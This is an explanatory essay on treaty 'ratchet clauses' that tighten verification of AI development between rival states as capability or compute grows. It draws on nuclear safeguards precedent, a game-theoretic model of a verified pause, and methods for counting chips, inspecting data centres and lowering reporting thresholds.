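# Verification requirements that tighten automatically as AI capability grows

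## What a ratchet clause is and why states might want one

A ratchet clause is a treaty provision that makes verification stricter when a named indicator passes a set level, without a new agreement. In a hypothetical treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), two rival states agree to report to each other every training run (the long computation that turns data into a model) above a certain size. For some years, each side only files its reports and compares the other's with what its own satellites and intelligence services find. Once a model in either country scores above an agreed mark on a shared set of capability tests, inspectors from the other country may enter the data centres where the large runs take place, at 48 hours' notice. The two governments do not need to negotiate again at that point, because both consented to the inspections when they signed the treaty.

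### The parts of the clause

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an overview of the available methods, defines verification as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that another is following an agreement's rules, usually by detecting violations. This definition leaves enforcement aside, which is useful here because a ratchet clause affects only how states find violations, such as a hidden data centre, and not what they do afterwards.

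Verification can be more or less strict even when the rule being verified stays the same. A detection goal sets how likely inspectors should be to find a violation of a given size within a given time. One treaty might set a goal of a 50% chance of finding a secret cluster of 10,000 AI chips within a year, and another a 90% chance within a month. If the chance of discovery is constant over time, the stricter goal requires a detection rate of about 2.3 per month, roughly 40 times the 0.058 per month that the other requires. "Tightening" verification can therefore mean adding duties, such as inspections on top of reports, or setting a more demanding goal for existing duties.

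Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Treaty proposals often use it because large runs need thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, noted that the other drivers of AI progress, algorithms and data, are harder to track. A treaty can use compute to decide which runs a state must report, when verification tightens, or both. The hypothetical treaty above uses compute only for reporting and test scores to decide when verification tightens.

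| Part of the clause | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The measured quantity on which the clause depends | The best score of any model in either country |
| Trigger level | The value at which the stricter requirement takes effect | The agreed mark on the tests |
| Measurement | The procedure for establishing the value: who tests, how and how often | A joint panel tests each newly trained large model |
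| Step | One increase in verification requirements, from one tier to the next | From reports alone to inspections at 48 hours' notice |
| Default rule | The rule for what happens if the parties do nothing or cannot agree | Inspections begin after 30 days unless both states vote to postpone them |

The default rule, which determines what happens if the states do nothing, is easy to overlook. If the treaty had only required the two states to meet and consider inspections once a model passed the trigger level, it would still have had an indicator and a trigger, but either state could have prevented inspections by doing nothing. Under a ratchet clause, the stricter regime begins unless both states agree to delay it, so a state that wants a delay has to persuade the other.

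Neither government in the example gives up a training run. Its developers may build what they like so long as the reports are true, and crossing the threshold changes only how closely the other side can inspect them. A different clause could use the same trigger to restrict development. Baker offers an illustration, without endorsing it, in which training should stop if a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level on an objective benchmark. States might well accept stricter inspection but refuse a stricter limit, since inspection requires money and some loss of secrecy, while a limit denies them the capability. Tightening the limits alone would be risky, because it increases the reward for cheating without increasing the chance of getting caught.

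Some proposals tighten limits and verification together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and build up to a full agreement, including restrictions on research that contributes to frontier AI (the most advanced systems). It proposes stages because the political will for the full agreement does not exist yet. Such stages depend on governments becoming willing, whereas a measurement triggers each step of a ratchet.

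### The trouble with a fixed level of inspection

Governments do not agree on when AI will decide the balance of power. If they all expected it within two years, they would all have reason to accept intrusive inspection now, and if they all thought it was forty years away, a yearly exchange of reports might be enough. They also disagree about whether there should be common rules at all. In November 2026 Donald Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

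Strict inspection burdens states from the first day, whatever AI later turns out to do. In the nuclear negotiations that Baker reviewed, states feared that inspectors would spy for foreign industry, complained about expense and interruptions at the sites, and objected to proposals that would have forced them to change national law. Baker expected governments to tolerate less for AI than they had for nuclear weapons, since AI security ranked fairly low among their priorities, though this might change as the risks became more pressing. Attitudes did shift in the nuclear case. According to an official history that Baker quotes, states in the early years would have regarded short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". Such inspections later became an important part of the system.

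A rule is easier to sign early, when neither side can be sure whom it will favour. If states wait to negotiate until there is proof that AI is dangerous or decisive, one of them will probably be ahead by then and know it, and each proposed inspection will look like a move against the leader or a favour to it. The need for monitoring may also grow during the wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives this result formally for a pause during which computing power keeps increasing. Governments are also slow. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI described the technology as "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", a warning that UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* repeats.

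A real argument for waiting to tighten verification is that governments may move quickly enough once they are frightened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as signs that threats on that scale can produce deep and relatively quick cooperation, even between the United States and the Soviet Union. But everyone could see those events, and the governments concerned could still negotiate afterwards. A rival's secret advance in AI might produce no visible event until it was too late to respond. In nuclear inspection, part of the repair took years even after governments had been frightened.

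### From flexible rules to automatic ones

From the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, worked under agreements that concentrated on the facilities a state had declared. According to experts whom Baker cites, the agreements had this focus because negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought that most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel cycle on their own. Far-reaching inspection rights also seemed politically out of reach, and the IAEA had no good method for finding hidden sites. Some of these beliefs were wrong and others stopped being true. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons, partly in buildings next to the ones it had declared.

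The IAEA's response is good evidence for writing powers into a treaty early. It began taking environmental samples and demanding design information sooner, which its existing agreements already allowed. For wider access it needed an Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that each state had to ratify. These protocols came into use only in the late 1990s, and they still don't cover every state. Both changes followed the same shock and involved the same inspectorate, but the first came much faster, in large part because states did not have to consent again.

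Baker concluded that the original negotiators had made fragile assumptions, built in too little flexibility and responded too slowly as the risks changed. Baker's lesson for AI was that states should begin with a limited verification system whose powers and precedents would let them close its gaps quickly. States should also, ideally, keep updating any compute threshold for high-risk training runs so that it still covers them as algorithms improve. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, estimate that training algorithms improve 2.5 times a year. At that pace, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years, far below a reporting threshold still set at 10^26.

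Baker's plan falls short of a ratchet clause because states close the gaps "if and when the political will arises", so each change requires political will again. Baker also conceded that the nuclear negotiators reasonably worried that states could use flexibility to weaken the system. A ratchet clause addresses part of that worry, because the parties agree on the direction of each change and the condition for it before anyone knows who will find it inconvenient.

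In a short consensus paper that *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio and 24 colleagues sought measures that would prepare governments for sudden AI breakthroughs and yet be politically feasible while people disagreed about timelines. The key, they wrote, was policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Demanding rules would take effect without further debate if AI advanced quickly, and would ease if progress slowed.

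A ratchet clause might persuade a sceptical government to sign. Suppose one government puts the chance that AI crosses the capability threshold within ten years at 5%, and its rival puts it at 80%. If strict inspection starts on the first day, the sceptical government is certain to bear the full burden. With a ratchet clause, its expected burden over those ten years is at most a twentieth of that, and less still because strict inspection would start later. The worried government gets strict inspection when it thinks inspection matters. Neither has to convince the other about the future of AI. Bengio and colleagues similarly argued that people who disagree about how advanced AI will become can still support requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

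The bargain works only for disagreements about whether and when AI capability will cross the threshold. Some governments may object to inspection most strongly in the same situation that triggers the tighter requirements. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that thinks this way has little to fear from inspection while its models are ordinary, but much to fear once they are strong. Postponing inspections may make that objection less pressing when the agreement is signed, but it does not remove it.

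Bengio and colleagues also wrote mainly about governments regulating companies. They called for national institutions that could license the development of exceptionally capable systems, halt it in response to worrying capabilities, and require developers to give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development. For the period before such rules were ready, they asked companies for "if-then" commitments, which are promises to adopt stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. They mentioned international agreements only briefly, saying that national institutions should be able to facilitate them. If a company shuts out auditors, a government can fine it or withdraw its licence. Two rival states have no such authority above them, and each inspection risks revealing secrets to a competitor. The article therefore gives much stronger support for the logic of an automatic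 trigger than for confidence that states would honour one.

Capability tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule it out, because a model that doesn't show the ability in one setting may show it in a slightly different one or after further training. Decisions that depend on these tests therefore need large safety margins, so a ratchet clause needs a trigger level well below the capability that the parties fear.

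### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments were discussing AI risk by the end of 2026, but their agreements did not include inspection. After a summit in Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The dialogue was to include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), and a ratchet clause with a capability indicator would need common tests of some kind. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classed the arrangements as voluntary, non-binding confidence-building measures with no enforcement or verification mechanisms. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states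 to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Verifying a system's risks differs from verifying that a state is keeping a treaty, though the same tests could serve both.

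No AI agreement known to be in force contains a ratchet clause. The US-China channel has no verification to tighten, and the UN framework was still only a request. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI, but Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Nuclear arms control has closer precedents. Baker describes rules for peaceful nuclear explosions, the kind once proposed for mining or digging canals, that authorised on-site inspection when an explosion came close enough to the permitted size, but only at the site of that explosion. The clause in the hypothetical AI treaty would go further, since a single test score would change the inspection rules for every large data centre in both countries.

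## Working out how much verification each stage needs

The drafters of a ratchet clause must decide how strict each tier should be. If a tier is too weak, members can gain by cheating, and if it is too strict, the agreement may do them more harm than good. Gan, an economist, works out both limits in a model of two rival countries that pause their most advanced AI development. The model's numbers are illustrative and unsuitable for a treaty. Its formulas are more useful because they show which quantities determine how strict a tier should be, and why the required strictness changes over the course of the agreement.

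### The time left to respond

In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. During the pause, both stop capability research but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The danger is that one secretly resumes capability research. If the follower does, the leader has until the follower catches up to find out and restart its own programme. The response window is the follower's catch-up time minus any delay between the discovery and the leader's restart.

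In Gan's calibration, the follower needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81% of the follower's initial progress, but these run out as the gap closes. The follower then has to cover the last stretch with its own research, which is slow.

The later in the pause a secret programme starts, the less time it needs to close the gap, even if the models that the two sides have declared stay the same. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a programme using the same share of a country's chips can do research twice as fast a year later. A programme that starts on the first day of the pause takes 12 months to close the gap. One that starts after a year of honest compliance would take 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years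 would take 5.74 months.

A fixed deadline for detection therefore becomes inadequate over time. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any secret programme within a year, which is reasonable at the start. If the follower cheats at month 12 and the inspectors find the programme ten months later, they have met their deadline, but the follower caught up more than a month before they found it. Gan lists a detection standard that tightens over time among the ways to sustain a longer agreement.

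Nuclear inspectors work with a comparable quantity called conversion time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's definition, which is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. For a given material, this depends mostly on chemistry and metalworking, so plutonium inspectors don't have to worry that it will halve by next year.

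### What makes cheating unprofitable

Each country in Gan's game either pauses or advances, which gives four possible payoffs. The table shows them for one country, before it pays for any monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | Cooperation, C = 2.5 | Waiting, S = 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | Unanswered breakout, T = 3.2 | Contested race, R = 1.0 |

These figures assume that a country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both countries pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

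Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not its rival does. Advancing gives it a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had held back.

Monitoring changes the value of a breakout. Let m be the monitoring intensity, the expected number of findings per month while a violation is going on, and let w be the response window in months. If findings arrive at random at this average rate, the chance that none arrives within the window is e^(−mw). A cheater that escapes notice gets T. If inspectors find the programme in time, the rival restarts and the cheater gets only R. On average a breakout is worth

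R + e^(−mw) × (T − R)

Keeping the agreement is worth C, so cheating does not pay as long as

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Here it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. It is also the average number of findings that monitoring has to produce over the window, however long the window is. If the window halves, the required rate of findings doubles.

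With a 12-month window, the rate has to be 0.0319 per month, which means an average wait of about 31 months for a finding. Even though this is slow, it gives inspectors a 32% chance of discovering a cheater within the window. That is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because a successful cheater gains only 0.7 over cooperation, while one caught in time loses 1.5.

All this assumes that the cheated country would restart. In the baseline it would, because a contested race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Gan also tried the much higher risks of the AI takeoff scenario used for the calibration, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. Under those risks, the leader would rather wait than race, the follower knows it, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat to restart works only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a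 race survivable enough.

A similar doubt applies to Plan A, a detailed scenario for a verified US-China deal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the response to a violation is to destroy the cheater's data centres, and the cheater could destroy the other side's in return. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises three objections, the most worrying of which is that a government might decide not to carry out the destruction. Stricter inspection does not deter cheating if nobody expects a violation to be punished.

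### What the parties will pay

Monitoring costs money and effort, and states can refuse to join. Gan writes the cost to each country as ηm, where η (eta) is the price of one unit of monitoring intensity. A country joins only if cooperation minus this cost is worth at least as much as the race it would face without an agreement:

C − ηm ≥ R, which means m ≤ (C − R) / η

This is the participation limit. When η is 27, it is 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings per month. An agreement is possible only if the intensity needed for deterrence is no higher than this limit, so the response window must be at least ξη / (C − R), which is 6.89 months in the example. Even then, the two countries might race, because racing is still an equilibrium if each expects the other to cheat.

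The limit depends heavily on how dangerous governments think a race would be. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and the rest from saved development costs. In Gan's milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement was supportable only for the first few days. Halving the cost of monitoring extended this to 5.3 months. Governments that doubt the danger of AI will not spend much on inspecting a rival, but too much fear of a race may leave a government unable to threaten to start one.

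In the example, the intensity that deters cheating at the start costs each country 0.86, more than half of what it gains from the agreement. Estimates for Plan A are far lower. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Gan's units can't be converted to dollars, but if hardware were the main expense, the participation limit would probably be much looser than in the example. However, η covers only resources, not the secrets that inspections might expose, and some governments would mind losing those secrets much more than the expense.

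### A schedule for the pause

The two formulas apply to any date in the pause. In the table below, the window and the intensity needed for deterrence are Gan's figures for a 36-month pause in which a country can restart without delay. The fourth column gives the intensity needed to limit a breakout's chance of success to 10%, which is a stricter aim than deterrence.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Intensity needed to deter | Intensity needed for a 10% success rate | Value of cooperation after paying to deter |
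|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.192 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 0.225 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 0.267 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 0.324 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.401 | 0.699 |

At month 18, the countries are still slightly better off with the agreement than with a race, which is worth 1.0. At month 18.9, the verification needed to deter a breakout reaches the most that the countries would accept. By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the verification needed would leave each country with 0.699, so both would refuse it.

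A ratchet clause whose steps follow the deterrence formula will therefore eventually require more inspection than the agreement is worth to the states that have to fund it, which can end the agreement. Capping inspection at the participation limit doesn't save the agreement either, because monitoring at that intensity would catch only 27% of breakouts by month 24, and deterrence needs 32%. The drafters have to know roughly where the limit lies, and either end the pause before reaching it or include a measure that moves it.

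Halving the cost of monitoring would make cooperation supportable through month 31.8. The game stops applying then, though deterrence has not failed, because so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no agreement in the first place. Gan also considers a treaty that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and verifies that it does. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. If it cuts the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, the last date at which cooperation is supportable moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

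The last supportable date falls to month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart after a finding, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Each month of delay therefore shortens the supportable agreement by about four months, so money spent on a faster response might do as much as money spent on inspectors.

Because a treaty tightens in steps while the requirement rises continuously, each tier has to be strict enough for the last day it covers. If the tiers changed every six months, the first would need an intensity of about 0.037 from the beginning, although 0.032 would be enough on the first day. A tier running from month 18 to month 24 would exceed the participation limit as soon as it began. A fixed timetable would allow slightly lower intensities, because stricter monitoring that begins in month 6 could also expose a secret programme that started in month 5. Gan solves each review date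 separately and does not include this effect.

### Why declared models are the wrong thing to watch

Over the first two years of the pause, the required monitoring intensity more than doubles, from 0.0319 to 0.0667, solely because the stock of chips has grown. AI capability has not visibly changed, since both countries have kept to the pause. Their best models are the ones they had at the start and would score the same on any shared set of tests.

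The hypothetical treaty in the previous section has a clause that brings in inspectors when a declared model passes a set score on capability tests. In a pause like this, that clause would stay in its lowest tier unless somebody openly broke the agreement. The problem is smaller where development continues, because test scores also rise, but they would still miss any danger from idle or civilian chips that a government could redirect. The indicator therefore has to include installed compute, wherever negotiators set the trigger levels.

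Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about Plan A without a formal game. The plan holds back software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI improving AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year could be over in about two weeks. By 2040 it might take less than a day, so detection that took several days could come too late.

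Gan's window shrinks much more gently. Under the square-root assumption, ten times the compute speeds up research only about threefold, and owning more chips doesn't bring the leader's ideas to the follower any faster. This disagreement matters a lot for a ratchet clause because the required monitoring is inversely proportional to the window. A window that shrank 25-fold would need 25 times the monitoring, far past the participation limit in the example. The last supportable date also depends on how fast chips accumulate. If compute doubled every three months, that date would come earlier in Gan's model, at month 10.9. Plan A projects slower growth than Gan does in the later 2030s, at most about a doubling each year, which would give its five-year pause from 2035 more time than the baseline suggests.

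States could also keep the requirement from rising by freezing the number of chips. With no growth in compute, a secret programme would need as long to catch up at month 24 as on the first day. The catch-up time would also be somewhat longer than 12 months from the start, because Gan's figure assumes that the follower's research keeps speeding up while it closes the gap. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, accepts that a version of the plan could limit compute instead of algorithms and that this would be easier to enforce. The discussion below it gives the reason for limiting algorithms anyway, which is that they, unlike chips, leak to secret projects.

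That discussion also quotes an estimate that a well-run Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting clear evidence. Even a share this small could matter, because the follower in Gan's calibration does its own research at a pace that 1.7% of the leader's compute would sustain. The comparison is loose because the percentages are of different totals, but a secret programme of roughly the size Gan assumes seems plausible.

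### Deterring a breakout and detecting one

At the deterrence threshold, a country that cheated would get away with it 68% of the time. The threshold deters a government with the assumed payoffs, but it gives much less protection against one that weighs the stakes differently.

If one country privately values strategic control at 6 rather than 4, its ξ is 0.575, and deterring it at the start takes an intensity of 0.048. If inspectors had set the first tier at 0.0319, that country would want to break out and would probably succeed. Satellite images can't reveal how much a country values strategic control, and a change of leadership could suddenly alter that value.

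A detection goal doesn't depend on what the cheater wants. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below some level β, monitoring has to satisfy

m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

For a β of 10%, the intensity has to be about 0.19 at the start of the pause and 0.40 at month 24. Both are six times what deterrence requires on the same date. Nuclear inspection has a similar target. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the modelling standards for IAEA safeguards set a target detection probability of around 90% for significant diversions of material. The IAEA also describes its safeguards as a deterrent, because they introduce the risk of early detection, so the same inspection system serves for both detection and deterrence.

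In Gan's example, the parties would not accept a 90% goal at any point. At the start, that goal requires three and a half times the participation limit. Even the weaker of the two hypothetical goals in the previous section, a 50% chance of discovery within a year, is slightly over the limit, at 0.058 against 0.0556. For the parties to accept the 90% goal, monitoring costs would have to be lower by a factor of about three and a half at the start and seven by month 24.

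A much longer window, about 41 months at the baseline price, would also work. The forum post *AI breakout time* proposes setting the limits of a pause so that a rogue team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, on the model of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed at one year. Its figures measure the time to reach a dangerous capability, not a rival's frontier, so they are not interchangeable with Gan's. But to get such a long window, governments would have to cap chips more tightly, and the post suggests destroying the weights of some of the strongest existing models. These measures go well beyond a clause that changes only how closely states inspect each other.

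The deterrence formula is best treated as giving the minimum amount of verification. A clause based on it alone depends on the negotiators having guessed the other side's payoffs correctly, so each tier should require as much verification beyond that minimum as the parties will pay for.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody has measured m. A treaty can require 0.05 findings per month, but no published record shows which mix of satellites, informants and site visits would achieve that rate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that it is hard to estimate from public information how well intelligence agencies can find hidden facilities. Of 20.2 million chips produced, it traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them and suggests that much of the rest could be traced too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. Hiding a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s (a standard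 Nvidia AI chip) would be difficult, but inspectors could not rule it out completely.

Better technology might sharply increase the intensity of verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines chips that could help to verify an agreement, argues that if verification is nearly real-time, a cheater would have to win perhaps within hours. In Gan's terms, m would be so high that the window would hardly matter. This would hold only for chips that carry the hardware, and a secret programme would presumably try to use chips without it.

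### Closer rivals and false alarms

Several of the baseline's assumptions favour the agreement. One is that the leader's window, the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats, stays constant at 12 months, even though a secret programme in the leading country would also benefit from more chips. If 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader is enough to settle the contest, the leader's window shrinks faster than the follower's, and the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

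More evenly matched countries have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but the same six-month lag, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up when the pause begins, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not reach an agreement at the baseline price, but they could start one at half that price. If they are also equal in capability, a cheater takes the lead immediately, and no finite amount of monitoring deters it unless a breakout counts only once it produces a sizeable lead. Plan A would push China and the United States towards this case, since Forethought expects China to nearly catch up in both compute and algorithms under the plan.

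Overtaking may also matter less than it does in the model. In the calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. A breakout is decisive in the game only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead. If the only thing that matters is reaching that final stage first, the follower has little reason to cheat, and the schedule above includes more inspection than necessary.

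In Gan's model, inspectors sometimes miss a violation but never report one that did not happen. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes other inspection games that allow for both errors. False alarms make a large difference here. If there is a 10% chance that one sets off a race even though both countries have complied, the gain from cooperation drops from 1.5 to 1.35. This raises the temptation to cheat and lowers what the parties will pay for verification, so the shortest workable window lengthens from 6.89 to about 9.8 months and cooperation can be sustained only until around month 8. More intensive monitoring would probably also produce more false alarms, in which case each tightening of the requirements would reduce the gain from cooperation it was meant to protect.

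## Choosing which requirements tighten

To make violations easier to find, a treaty must assign duties to inspectors and governments, such as reporting training runs, counting chips or admitting visitors at short notice. A step in a ratchet clause changes one or more of these duties. Some changes alter only a number, such as the notice period, and officials can apply them the next day. Others need equipment or staff to be prepared long before the trigger.

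### What a step can change

| Duty | What it can detect | Time to set up | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting training runs above a set size | Undeclared runs, once other evidence turns them up | Short | Date and size of runs, and in stricter versions code and data |
| Declaring and counting chips | Missing or diverted chips | About four months in one draft treaty | Location and capacity of data centres |
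| Admitting inspectors | Undeclared chips or work at a known site | Possible now | Layout and equipment of the site |
| Continuous monitoring | Forbidden training between visits | Months to years, depending on the equipment | Data traffic, perhaps including users' data |
| Opening training records | False accounts of what the chips did | Supervised reading now, independent reruns later | Code, data and training methods |
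| Letting outsiders test models | Abilities that the size of a run does not show | Simple tests now, tamper-resistant ones later | A model's strengths and weaknesses |

Reporting detects little by itself, because a government that trains a model in secret will not report it, but a report does give inspectors a statement to check. The reporting requirement can tighten by covering smaller training runs or by requiring more information about each one. A first tier might require only the date, place and size. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, its technical body would get supervised access to all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

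Chip counts limit how much computing power a secret programme could have. Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The draft discusses a gradual version, in which states declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. It notes that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips. A ratchet clause has the same weakness if it reveals which sites inspectors will count next.

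*Introducing Plan A* assumes that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total. Of the 20.2 million chips mentioned earlier, 1.5% is about 300,000. If the stock grew tenfold, inspectors would have to account for 99.85% of it to keep the number of missing chips from rising.

Inspectors could begin visiting known data centres immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If a forbidden run takes 100 days at a declared site and inspectors arrive at random four times a year on average, the chance that at least one visit falls within the run is 67%. With twelve visits a year, it is 96%. This assumes that the inspectors recognise the run when they see it, which is doubtful if the operators had 48 hours' notice. Operators can stop a program in seconds but can't empty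 a large data centre in two days, so shorter notice helps mainly against moving hardware. To find out what the chips are computing, inspectors need a method that works between visits.

One option is restricting the data that can leave a group of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a chatbot's answers are short. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside, which could carry answers but not the data needed to train a model across many such groups. This would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. Secure processors that compare a chip's memory with its declared work are more ambitious, though engineers could probably design and test one version in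 under two years. A clause that relies on such equipment should require states to install it well before the trigger, so that they only have to switch it on when the requirement tightens.

Training records can be used to account for a data centre's chip time. The operator lists what every chip did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to check the list. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden run. At the speed the draft treaty assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, or 117 H100s for 100 days. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 99% of them, the remaining 3,000 a month would be enough for a 10^24 run within four months, but a 10^25 run would take more than three years. A lower limit on training therefore requires more complete records. The reruns also need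 a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the jobs, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

Tests by outsiders can show progress that compute figures do not reflect. In the draft treaty, the technical body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits were still low enough. Other governments might see a summary but would not get the model. The testers must also know that the developer has given them the real model. Secure hardware could confirm that the tested model's weights, its numerical parameters, match those in use, but existing chips may not withstand tampering by a determined state.

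Apart from the chip count, these duties do little to reveal an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on declared facilities than on hidden ones. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven a register of chip locations, but only five protect whistleblowers. If a clause tightened the rules only at declared sites, a cheater would have more reason to use undeclared ones. Each step should therefore also strengthen the search for missing chips.

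### A reporting threshold that has to fall

As algorithms improve, a fixed reporting threshold covers less every year. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, the threshold needed after t years to cover the same capability is

L(t) = L₀ / g^t

where L₀ is the original threshold. If g is 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to fall to 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, after two years. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at about 3 × 10^24, would escape the original threshold but not the lower one.

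The draft treaty's factor of three comes from Ho and colleagues' March 2024 work on language models. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 2.5 would put the threshold at 1.6 × 10^24. Both figures may be too low for late 2026. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and pointed to accelerating AI-assisted AI development. The last two rows of the table use hypothetical faster rates to show how much the results depend on this factor.

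| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years | H100s needed to reach the two-year threshold in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 187 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 130 |
| 5 times | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 47 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 |

The number of chips matters because small facilities are hard to see. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, because its large cooling plant looks unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The original threshold of 10^25 corresponds to about 1,170 H100s running for 100 days, which is already hard to see from orbit. Two years later, the same capability might need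 little more than one container of chips. Inspectors can enforce a lower threshold only if they know where the chips went.

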